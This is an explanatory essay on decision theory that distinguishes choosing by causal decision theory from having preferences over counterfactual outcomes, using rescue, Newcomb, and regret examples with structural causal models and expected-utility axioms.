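# Valuing what would have happened without choosing by causal decision theory

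## What is the difference between choosing by causes and caring about what would have happened?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent can use causal reasoning to choose, by asking what each available action would bring about. It can also use causal reasoning to define what it wants, since people sometimes care about events that never took place. For example, a doctor may care whether a patient would have recovered without treatment, and a donor may care whether a clinic would have opened without her money.

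Ruth and Tom have each pulled a drowning swimmer out of the sea. Ruth values only the swimmer's survival. Tom values having made the difference, so he wants the swimmer to live and also wants it to be true that the swimmer would have died if he had stayed on the beach. If a lifeguard was a few strokes behind and would have saved the swimmer anyway, Ruth still has what she wanted, but Tom does not. These values alone don't determine how either rescuer decides whether to dive in. Each also needs a rule for ranking actions based on beliefs and wants, and there is more than one such rule.

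### Two choice rules

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A choice rule ranks actions, given beliefs and a utility function. The rules discussed here all rank actions by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. They use different probabilities as weights.

The weights have to vary with the action in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives numbers for a similar case, in which the student has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Studying then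 has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6, even though not studying is better both for anyone sure to pass and for anyone sure to fail.

Nobody defends the student. Theorists part company over actions that are a sign of a good state without doing anything to produce it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an action by expected utility conditional on the news that the agent takes it:

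EDT value of A = sum over states S of P(S given A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S given A) is an ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence in S on the supposition that A is true. The rule does not need the notion of a cause, and its defenders count this as a merit because conditional probability is far better understood than causal influence.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the expected utility they would bring about, holding fixed the agent's credences about whatever the actions cannot affect. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent is uncertain among dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, written K, fully specifies what would result from each available action.

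CDT value of A = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × U(A and K)

The weights P(K) are the same for every action, because no action can change which K is true. K contains all the causal information.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's formula was preceded by a proposal that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis in 1972 and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978. Stalnaker suggested that agents should weight outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to do A, S would obtain". But if a coin is never tossed, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, in which case the weights do not add up to one. Lewis's formula avoids probabilities of such conditionals, but the problem returns for anyone whose utility function depends on how the coin would have landed.

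### Newcomb's problem

The standard case on which EDT and CDT disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing, or left it empty if it expected two-boxing.

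| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 to an evidential agent. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

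A causal agent starts from the fact that nothing can now change what the closed box holds. Let p be her credence that it holds the million. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes.

Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers leave richer because the money was already in the closed box when they chose. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. The chapter also imagines a friend who can see into the closed box and signals which choice would pay better. She would signal "take both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice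 without seeing the signal, even if no such friend exists.

Another argument against EDT is that it can lead an agent to pay to avoid information, which causal theorists find odd. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the closed box unless the agent hands over a tenth of the million. An evidential agent pays, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and a forecast that she will take both is strong evidence that the closed box is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen (2024) with a proof that only CDT respects the value of information. It also reports a concession by causal theorists that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, even if two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are set.

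The same structure appears in cases without a predictor. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook chapter gives smoking a small positive value and cancer a large negative one, and sets the probability of cancer at 80% for smokers and 20% for everyone else. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Some evidentialists reply that the urge to smoke is already the bad news, so an agent who has noticed the urge learns nothing more about the gene by smoking. This reply works only when the agent can observe whatever connects the act with the bad state.

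In all of these cases, the agents who disagree want exactly the same thing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent by stipulation cares only about money, and two-boxers value the million as much as one-boxers do. They disagree only about the choice rule. Ruth and Tom differ in what they want, and describing that difference requires a model in which "would have died" has a definite meaning.

### Three causal questions about one beach

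The usual tool is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of variables, equations that set each variable's value based on its causes, and a probability distribution over the background conditions, which are the inputs the equations don't determine.

Suppose that a swimmer gets into trouble every day at Ruth's beach, and that a lifeguard is on duty on half of the days. Ruth cannot see him from where she lies. When he is there, however, some half-heard noise makes her inclined to stay put, and she has never noticed the effect. On nine days in ten she acts as that inclination would suggest, diving if there is no guard and staying if there is one. On the tenth she is in a contrary mood and does the reverse. The swimmer lives if Ruth dives or the guard is on duty, and otherwise dies. The arrows run from causes to effects:

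```
Mood ───► Dive ───► Swimmer
           ▲           ▲
           │           │
           └── Guard ──┘
```

Guard and mood are the background conditions, and together they determine everything else. For each combination of them, the model also gives two potential outcomes, where a potential outcome is what would happen in those conditions if the agent took a given action.

| Background conditions | Probability | What Ruth does | Swimmer if she dives | Swimmer if she stays |
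|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, usual mood | 0.45 | stays | lives | lives |
| Guard, contrary mood | 0.05 | dives | lives | lives |
| No guard, usual mood | 0.45 | dives | lives | dies |
| No guard, contrary mood | 0.05 | stays | lives | dies |

The question "How does the swimmer fare when Ruth stays on the beach?" has three possible meanings, each with a different answer.

Someone who keeps a log of the beach may want to know which events tend to occur together. Ruth stays on 50% of all days, and on 45% of all days she stays and a guard is there. So the swimmer lives on 90% of the days when she stays, and her staying is evidence that a guard is there.

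Someone else may want to know what would happen if a friend held Ruth back every day, whatever her inclination. Answering this requires the do-operator, which sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. Writing do(Dive = no) deletes the arrows from Mood and Guard into Dive, replaces the equation for Dive with the constant "no", and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With Ruth held back, the swimmer lives exactly when there is a guard, which is on 50% of days. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong forum post that introduces Pearl's method, calls this operation "surgery" and gives another beach example. To evaluate "if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers", one keeps the day as Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, ignores the season that normally influences the weather, and computes the number of visitors.

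The remaining question is about a single day. Ruth dived this morning and the swimmer lived. Would the swimmer have lived if she hadn't dived? We first update the probabilities of the background conditions, because her dive is evidence about them. Ruth dives on 50% of all days, and on 5% of all days she dives while a guard is there, so the chance that he was there this morning is 10%. We then set Dive to "no" and rerun the equations with the updated probabilities. This gives a 10% chance that the swimmer would have lived, so Ruth's dive very probably saved a life. An experimenter could check the 50% chance of survival without a dive by holding Ruth back on randomly chosen days. Nobody can check the 10% in that direct way, since no one sees the same morning both with and without the dive.

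EDT uses the first sort of number, the 90%, and CDT uses the 50%. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes CDT as a mechanical procedure in the same terms. The agent finds the variable for its own action, replaces it with a constant for each option in turn, computes the expected payoff each time, and picks the option with the highest. In Newcomb's problem, this replacement cuts any link between the act and whatever the predictor looked at, so the agent's credence about the closed box is the same for both options and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff.

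An agent that evaluates its options by surgery on a causal model does not have to two-box. *Decision theory* describes agents that intervene on a variable upstream of the act, such as their own inner circuitry. If the predictor scanned that circuitry, setting it to the one-boxing kind also puts the million in the box, so these agents take one box. CDT, as the term is used here, intervenes on the act itself.

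The two are easy to confuse because causal decision theorists also talk about what would happen. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* states the rule as choosing by the "counterfactual consequences" of one's physical act. The agent imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the act, and runs the laws of physics forward. Brian Hedden has proposed renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory". But the agent uses these counterfactuals while deliberating, to judge how good the result of each option would be. Ruth can deliberate this way and, once the swimmer is safe, have no interest in what would have happened without her. Tom still cares afterwards, and his satisfaction depends on what would have happened that particular morning without him.

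### Four combinations

The choice rule may be causal or not, and the objects of preference may be actual outcomes or counterfactual ones. These two distinctions combine to give four cases, which the table fills in using the beach example. Tom has the same habits as Ruth and knows as little about the guard. Ruth has a utility of 1 if the swimmer lives and 0 otherwise. Tom has a utility of 1 if the swimmer lives and would have died without him, and 0 otherwise. Each cell shows how much better diving is than staying, before counting the effort of the swim.

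| | Ruth: the swimmer lives | Tom: he made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-causal rule (EDT) | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Causal rule (CDT) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

An evidential Ruth sees little point in diving, because her staying would be a sign that a guard is there to make the rescue. An evidential Tom is eager to dive, because his diving would be a sign that no guard is there and that the rescue will count. If the effort of swimming carries a penalty of 0.3, the evidential Ruth stays on the beach and the other three dive. If the penalty is 0.7, only the evidential Tom dives. Changing either the rule or the preference while keeping the other fixed can therefore change the act. The equality of the two entries in the causal row doesn't depend on these particular numbers, as the formal version of Tom's utility function will show.

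Preferences like Tom's are not unusual. Moral philosophers disagree on this point even when stating the basic principle of consequentialism. Hajek's *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* compares two formulations. On one, the right act is the one with the best consequences. On the other, from Julia Driver, an act's rightness depends on its consequences relative to those of the alternatives. Harm is a clearer example. On a natural reading, "the treatment harmed the patient" means that the patient would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, uses causal models to define harm in this spirit, and argues that any definition based only on what in fact happened will fail to identify the harmful action in some cases. If that is right, an agent who wants to avoid doing harm has a preference from the right-hand column, whatever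 rule the agent chooses by.

All four cells can be described, but people disagree about how to interpret them, and the top-right cell is the hardest. On one view, an evidential agent with Tom's preferences has causal content in what it wants but not in how it chooses. On a rival view, this is CDT under another name, with the causal reasoning moved from one part of the formula to another. The rival view has some support, because in Newcomb's problem a suitable preference about what the other choice would have yielded leads even an evidential agent to take both boxes. Also, Lewis's K, which a causal agent averages over, lists the results of every available action, including the ones the agent will pass up, so it already contains the facts Tom cares about.

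Part of the difficulty is the notion of preference. Economists usually treat preference as basic and infer utilities from it, using the principle that a rational agent prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. But Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, observes that expected utility comes in a causal and an evidential version, so the principle yields two corresponding notions of preference, and he sees no need to choose between them. Representation theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from a pattern of preferences, are similarly flexible. In 1999 James Joyce proved one that yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets its probabilities. If utilities are nothing over and above such patterns, the columns of the table are not fully independent of the rows. The columns are unproblematic, however, for someone who thinks that Tom's wish to have mattered is a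 fact about Tom, which he could report before facing any choice.

Tom's preference depends on a variable that can be called a "causal decision node". This is the variable for the agent's own action in a causal model, when the utility function sets it to a hypothetical value to work out what would have happened. The name is descriptive and has no established source. In graphs of decision problems, a "decision node" is where the agent chooses its action. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Gorman and a co-author, uses "decision node" this way for an AI system and pairs it with a "utility node" for the quantity that the system tries to maximise.

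In Tom's case the node is Dive. To evaluate a morning on which he dived, his utility function sets Dive to "no", leaves the guard where he was, and works out what happens to the swimmer. The word "causal" in the name refers to that operation, not to how Tom chooses. A causal agent also sets Dive, but before acting and for each option still open. Tom's utility function would still set Dive to "no" even if a wave had already swept him off the rocks and he could no longer stay ashore.

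## How is "what would have happened" written into a utility function?

To turn Tom's wish to have made the difference into a utility function, we need a causal model of the rescue, a copy of that model in which he stays on the beach, and a rule that gives a number to each pair of results.

Suppose Tom moves to a beach with no lifeguard. Of the swimmers who get into trouble there, 70% are strong enough to get back alone, and the other 30% will drown unless someone helps. Everyone who gets help survives. The model has an action variable D (Tom helps or stays), an outcome variable Y (the swimmer lives or dies) and two background conditions, the swimmer's strength and Tom's mood. Tom's mood determines what he does and is independent of the swimmer's strength, so for now his choice gives no evidence about her strength. Under the equation for Y, she lives if Tom helps or if she is strong.

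Next, we copy the action and the outcome. The copies, D* and Y*, share their background conditions with the originals, because the question is about this swimmer on this day. We keep the equation for the outcome unchanged, but replace the equation for D* with a fixed baseline action, which here is staying on the beach. (Other baselines are possible, and the choice among them can matter a great deal.) Y* is then what would have happened to the swimmer if Tom had stayed. Finally, we add a utility that takes both Y and Y* as inputs. It equals 1 if she lives in Y and dies in Y*, and 0 otherwise.

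```
Mood ──► D ──────────► Y ───────────┐
                       ▲            ▼
                    Strength     Utility
                       ▼            ▲
         D* = stay ──► Y* ──────────┘
```

There are four possible histories:

| Swimmer | Tom | Y | Y* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | helps | lives | lives | 0 |
| Weak | helps | lives | dies | 1 |
| Strong | stays | lives | lives | 0 |
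| Weak | stays | dies | dies | 0 |

In the first two rows, Tom does the same thing and the swimmer fares equally well, but the utilities differ, so utility cannot depend only on the action and the actual outcome. The expected utility of helping is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

Staying is worth exactly 0, because when Tom stays, the copy matches the original and he cannot have made a difference. They match because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Khamseh calls this the consistency rule in *Methods for Causal Inference*, a set of university lecture slides. The rule can fail once chance enters the model.

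### Three steps and a twin network

Tom can't fill in the last column of that table unless he knows how strong the swimmer was, and usually he doesn't. He can still work out a probability by the same method that gave 10% for Ruth's morning dive. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls the method's three steps abduction (updating the background conditions on everything observed), action (replacing the equation for the act) and prediction (running the altered model).

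Suppose the swimmer's head had already gone under when Tom reached her, and that this happens to 60% of weak swimmers and 10% of strong ones. Among all swimmers, 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% are weak and go under, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% are strong and go under, so the chance that this one was weak is 18/25, or 72%. If we set the action to "stay" and rerun the equation for the outcome, a weak swimmer drowns, so there is a 72% chance that Tom has what he wanted. If her head had still been above water, the chance would be 16%. Swimmers go under 25% of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.3, which is the value of helping before he knew anything about her.

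The order of the steps matters. Suppose we first intervened to set Tom's action to "stay", and only then took account of her survival. In the altered model only strong swimmers live, so we would infer that she was strong and would have been fine without him. The same reasoning would apply to every successful rescue, so we would conclude that no rescuer had ever saved anyone. The error arises because her survival was observed in the world where Tom helped, but this order treats it as an observation of the world where he stays.

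Khamseh's slides illustrate this point with a drinker who has waited 40 minutes at one bar and wonders how long she would have waited at another. Her wait is useful evidence, since it may mean that it is a holiday weekend and every bar is busy. But a formula that sets the bar to the second one and also conditions on a wait of 40 minutes uses the same symbol for the actual wait and the hypothetical one. The asterisk in Y* distinguishes the two.

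Ordinary English makes the same distinction. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". On Pearl's account, we hold Kennedy's death fixed when we evaluate the first sentence and leave it open for the second. Tom's preference is about the second kind of conditional. "If Tom didn't get her out, she got out some other way" is true of any swimmer now standing on the beach, so it doesn't show whether Tom made a difference.

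The diagram above is a twin network, devised by Pearl and Alexander Balke, which performs all three steps at once. One enters the evidence in the half that represents the actual world and reads the answer from the other half, which the evidence affects through the shared background conditions. For questions that involve both halves, *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) describes adding a yes-or-no variable that depends on variables in each half and is true exactly when they take the values of interest. Tom's utility also depends on variables in both halves, but its values are numbers.

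The missing arrow into D* also matters. *Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) discusses a case where people with worse headaches take more aspirin. If the arrow from headache to dose stayed in the hypothetical half, choosing a larger dose to ask about would change our estimate of how bad the real headache was. Likewise, Tom's decision to compare himself with someone who stays ashore should not be evidence about the swimmer.

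### Dependency hypotheses

Survival rates alone don't always determine what would have happened. Balke and Pearl (2013) illustrate this with two party guests in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a conference paper from 1994. Ann's attendance influences Bob's, and he does what she does 90% of the time. If both are absent tonight, the 90% rate alone doesn't determine the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had.

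The answer depends on why he makes exceptions. If he sometimes misses parties that Ann attends because he is ill or has work to finish, the answer is about 90%. If the exceptions instead come from days when he is angry with her and does the opposite of whatever she does, then the absence of both shows that he isn't angry tonight, and the answer is 100%. Both mechanisms produce the same observed frequencies.

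Balke and Pearl's remedy is to sort all the unknown factors by their effect. When the cause and the effect each take two values, the effect can depend on the cause in only four ways, however complicated the factors behind it are. For the swimmers, the types are:

- lives either way
- lives only if helped
- lives only if left alone
- dies either way

On Tom's beach, 70% of swimmers are of the first type and 30% are of the second. We can infer these shares from the survival rates only because every helped swimmer survives. If only 90% of helped swimmers survived, the share who live only if helped could be anything from 20% to 30%.

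Each type is a small version of Lewis's dependency hypothesis K. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow spells K out as a conjunction of conditionals, one for each action, of the form "if I were to do this, that would follow". In the simplest version, every conditional specifies a definite outcome. K doesn't include what the agent actually does, so Tom's mood is not part of K, but the swimmer's strength determines which K is true.

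With K in hand, one formula covers all the agents discussed so far:

value of action a = sum over hypotheses K of weight(K, a) × v(a, K)

The choice rule determines the weight, which is P(K given a) in EDT and P(K) in CDT. The other term, v(a, K), is the utility of doing a when K is true, and it expresses what the agent wants. Let Y_K(a) be the outcome that K assigns to a. Ruth cares only that the swimmer lives, so her v depends on Y_K(a) and nothing else in K. Tom's v also depends on Y_K(stay). In general, v may depend on all of K.

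| | v depends only on the outcome of a | v depends on all of K |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | sum of P(K given a) × u(Y_K(a)) | sum of P(K given a) × v(a, K) |
| CDT | sum of P(K) × u(Y_K(a)) | sum of P(K) × v(a, K) |

In the left-hand column, u is an ordinary utility function over actual outcomes. The weight and v can vary independently, which is the formal argument that caring about what would have happened is distinct from choosing by causal decision theory.

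The two settings give different results on the new beach if Tom's choice is evidence about the swimmer's condition. Suppose that, without noticing it, he helps more readily when a swimmer is in real trouble, so that half of the swimmers he helps are weak, compared with a tenth of those he leaves. He helps on half of all occasions, which keeps the overall share of weak swimmers at 30%. Helping is now worth 0.5 to Tom if he is evidential and still 0.3 if he is causal. If Ruth has the same habits, helping beats staying by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when she is evidential and by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when she is causal.

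The causal Ruth and the causal Tom have the same number, as they did on the first beach. In the formula, the causal Ruth's gain from helping is the probability that help would save the swimmer minus the probability that it would kill her. The causal Tom's gain is only the probability that help would save her, so the two gains are equal whenever help never kills. Suppose that 5% of swimmers panic when someone grabs them, and would drown if helped but get back safely if left alone, while 30% still need help and 65% live either way. Then Ruth's gain falls to 0.25, but Tom's stays at 0.3 because his utility function contains no penalty for a swimmer he drowns.

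A doctor might want the opposite emphasis. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, consider a physician who must choose between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. A "standard utility", in their terms, depends on the decision and on the outcome that follows it. A "counterfactual utility" depends on the decision and on the outcomes under both treatments. Only the second can count a death that the drug causes as worse than a death that the drug would have prevented, which is one way to express "do no harm". They also write regret as a counterfactual utility, adding to the actual payoff a term for how far it beats or falls short of the alternative, with shortfalls weighing more. (Whether such utilities satisfy the usual axioms of rational preference is a matter of dispute.)

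The left-hand column of the table still contains a "would", since Y_K(a) is what would happen if the agent did a. One might worry that this already makes Ruth's preferences counterfactual. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* writes the causal value of an act as the product of three matrices: the agent's credences, a function that gives what the act would bring about in each possible world, and the desirabilities of those worlds. Because the terms are matrices, we can group the "would" function with the credences, as most presentations do, or with the desirabilities, as Gallow prefers, and get the same result.

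But regrouping does not make Ruth value things as Tom does. Even when the "would" function is grouped with the desirabilities, it measures only how good the act's own result would be, and for the act Ruth performs, that result is what actually happens. Her utility function never compares it with the result of a different act.

### Why an evidential agent can have these preferences

Although EDT does without the notion of a cause, an evidential agent can use Tom's utility function because Y* is an ordinary random variable within the model. The background conditions fix its value just as they fix the value of Y. Pearl points out that a probability distribution over the background conditions therefore gives a definite probability to any statement about outcomes under hypothetical actions, including a combined statement that looks contradictory, such as "she lives if he helps and she dies if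 he stays". An evidential Tom can ask how likely Y* is to be "dies", given the news that he helps, just as he can ask how likely rain is given a falling barometer. He needs the do-operator only to define Y* and never has to apply it to his own options.

Mlodozeniec and Pearl disagree about how much causal language even the definition needs. In the aspirin case, a friend reports that she took a certain dose before an exam and that her headache lasted long enough to spoil it. To work out whether a larger dose would have cleared the headache in time, Mlodozeniec and colleagues write a single joint probability distribution over the actual and hypothetical headaches, which share the same initial severity, and condition on her report. They regard the do-operator as convenient shorthand for building such distributions, whereas Pearl has maintained that causal questions need the additional vocabulary.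 Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the disagreement is mostly about words, because some people use "statistical" to cover only associations among observed variables.

This disagreement matters little for an agent like Tom. On either view, someone has to decide which equations carry over to the hypothetical world and which conditions the two worlds share, and the case of Ann and Bob shows that frequencies in the actual world may not settle this. Tom's credences must therefore cover mechanisms as well as events. If his possible worlds listed only who did what and who survived, the world where the rescue mattered would be identical to the world where it didn't, so no utility function could assign them different values.

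### When there is only a chance of what would have happened

The construction also assumes that K settles which outcome would have followed from each available action, an assumption philosophers call counterfactual determinacy. The untossed coin may be an exception. If it is, Gallow shows in his paper on counterfactual decision theory, Stalnaker's rule assigns a value of zero to a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 on heads, because "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero. The rule therefore ranks the bet no worse than declining it.

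Lewis held that there is a fact about how likely each outcome would be under each action, though there need not be a fact about which outcome would occur. His K specifies these chances. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, who developed their own versions of CDT, allow that even the chances may be indeterminate.

Suppose that the swimmers are all equally strong, and that each has a 0.7 chance of getting back without help, depending on currents that are not determined in advance. There is now only one hypothesis K, which gives a swimmer a chance of survival of 1 if helped and 0.7 if not. Ruth needs only these chances to value helping at 1 and staying at 0.7. But Tom's utility depends on whether this swimmer would have died, and K contains no such fact. He could repair his utility function in several ways, which give different results.

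He could insist that there is a fact about what the currents would have done to her, and count it among the background conditions. Helping is then worth 0.3 again. Structural causal models make the same assumption, because under their standard definition of a counterfactual, the actual and counterfactual worlds share every source of randomness. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that some sources should not be shared. Unexplained variation in headaches should carry over to the world in which the friend takes more aspirin if it comes from her weight or general health, since she is the same person there, but not if it comes from small manufacturing differences between tablets, since she would have swallowed a different tablet.

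Alternatively, Tom could let chance events in the copy turn out independently of those in the actual world. Helping is still worth 0.3, but the consistency rule now fails. If he stays on the beach, the swimmer has a 0.7 chance of living in the actual world and an independent 0.3 chance of dying in the copy. With probability 0.21, she lives and "would have died", so Tom gets a utility of 1 even though he didn't try to rescue her. Staying is therefore worth 0.21, and the advantage of helping shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09.

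Tom could also put the chances of survival into his utility function. Koch and colleagues object to a proposal of this kind by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil because there is more than one way to carry it out. With 1 for survival and 0 for death, Tom's original utility can be written either as a comparison, which gives 1 if Y is greater than Y* and 0 otherwise, or as the product Y × (1 − Y*). The two forms agree whenever both outcomes are definite. But if the chance of survival is 1 with help (Y) and 0.7 without (Y*), the comparison gives 1 and the product gives 0.3. Koch and colleagues show that this kind of difference can change which decision comes out best. Under the comparison, Tom gets the same utility from helping a swimmer who had a 99% chance of getting back alone as from helping one who had no chance.

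## Are preferences over counterfactual outcomes coherent?

Tom's utility function gives a number to every way the rescue might go, but that does not show that his preferences are rational. Decision theorists usually require rational preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Some critics argue that counterfactual utilities violate this requirement.

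### A cycle among three options

Suppose a friend offers Vera a betting slip. A spinner will land on red, green or blue with equal probability, and the slips pay as follows:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 | £2 | £3 |
| B | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| C | £3 | £1 | £2 |

Vera wants to do better than she would have done with the slip she turned down. Large differences matter to her much more than small ones, so she squares each difference, counts it as positive when she comes out ahead and negative when she falls behind, and averages over the three colours. If she takes A and rejects B, she is £1 behind on red, £1 behind on green and £2 ahead on blue. Taking A over B is therefore worth (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, and taking B over A is worth −2/3. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A.

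Whichever slip Vera holds, she prefers another. If she starts with B, she will pay a penny to swap it for A, a second penny to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She then holds B again but has lost three pennies, which makes her a money pump. Ruth, who cares only about what actually happens, would be indifferent between the slips because each pays £1, £2 or £3 with equal probability, so Vera's cycle comes entirely from her comparisons.

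Vera fits regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed in 1982 to explain how people choose under risk. On this theory, people expect to feel regret if the rejected option turns out better and to rejoice if it turns out worse, and they choose with those feelings in mind. In Bell's version, as Koch and colleagues present it, the utility of receiving y when the other option would have paid y* is:

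y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y*)), where λ is positive

The added term gives shortfalls more weight than equal gains. Bell's formula ranks the three slips in the same cycle for every positive λ, because it gives one difference of £2 more weight than two differences of £1.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, construct a medical version with three treatments for latent tuberculosis. The numbers are hypothetical:

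| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Between a half and two-thirds of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between a half and two-thirds would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. As with the swimmers, these are ranges because the outcome rates under each treatment don't determine exact proportions. A doctor who compares treatments in pairs,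 and always switches to the one that helps at least as many patients as it harms, would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud attribute this doctor's cyclic preferences to a way of counting that gives saving a patient from death no more weight than sparing a patient some nausea. They recommend ranking treatments by the expected utility of actual outcomes, which cannot produce a cycle. Their diagnosis is incomplete, because Vera takes the size of each difference into account and still has cyclic preferences.

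### Fixing the baseline

Vera's utility for A depends on B when B is the alternative and on C when C is, so A has no single value across her choices. Tom's baseline is always staying on the beach, so his standard of comparison doesn't change.

Suppose Vera does the same and compares every slip with A. Then A is worth 0, B −2/3 and C 2/3, so she ranks C first, A second and B third, and will no longer pay to swap C for B. Preferences cannot form a cycle under any counterfactual utility with a fixed baseline. In the formula that separates weights from values, v(a, K) then depends only on the action and the dependency hypothesis. EDT and CDT each average it into one number per action and rank the actions by that number.

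Vera still has to choose a baseline, and her ranking depends on that choice. If she compares every slip with B, A comes first, and if she compares every slip with C, B comes first. If she instead compares each slip with both of the others at once, each gains 2/3 against one and loses 2/3 against the other, so she is indifferent between all three.

Koch and colleagues, restating results from the literature on regret theory, show that a cleverer measure of regret would not fix the pairwise method. Suppose an agent applies the same utility function to every pair of gambles and treats the two members of a pair alike. Her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive, however the results of the gambles are correlated, only if that function is the sum of an ordinary utility for the actual outcome and a term that has the same value whichever option she takes. Such a term cannot affect her choice between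 the two. So if regret ever changes what she chooses from a pair, her preferences over some gambles are cyclic.

### The axioms of expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks those lotteries by expected utility. Koch and colleagues keep the axioms but change the prizes. A prize in their lotteries is a complete record of a case: the action taken, the outcome under every available action, and background facts about the person affected. The axioms are:

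- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, she finds p at least as good as r.
- Independence: if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if she prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.

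Their Theorem 1 states that an agent's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility function represents them, meaning that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

As Koch and colleagues say, the theorem is an immediate application of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, because the original proof doesn't depend on what the prizes are. The theorem is useful because it shows where critics and defenders of counterfactual utility disagree. "A, when B was the alternative" and "A, when C was the alternative" are different records, so Vera can rank them differently without contradicting herself. Her ranking on the larger space is transitive, with her three preferred choices tied at 2/3 and the three rejected ones tied at −2/3.

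This kind of coherence does not stop her from losing pennies. If she considers only the latest offer each time, she will still make all three swaps. She avoids the loss if she settles on a fixed baseline, or on a comparison with all three slips, before the first offer and then sticks to it.

The framework also requires a lot of the agent, who has to rank policies across different populations as well as within one, as an official might if she could afford to run a programme in only one of two cities. Koch and colleagues need these comparisons to determine the utility function, because adding a term that depends on the potential outcomes but not on the action would not change choices within a single population.

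Adding an axiom that makes counterfactual outcomes irrelevant recovers ordinary utilities. The axiom requires an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries if they involve the same action, the same background facts and the same probabilities of actual outcomes, whatever would have happened under other actions. By Theorem 2, a standard utility function represents the agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy this axiom and the original four.

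Tom would rather help a weak swimmer than a strong one, even though both survive. This preference violates only the additional axiom, so anyone who calls him irrational cannot appeal to transitivity or independence and has to argue that what would have happened should not matter to him.

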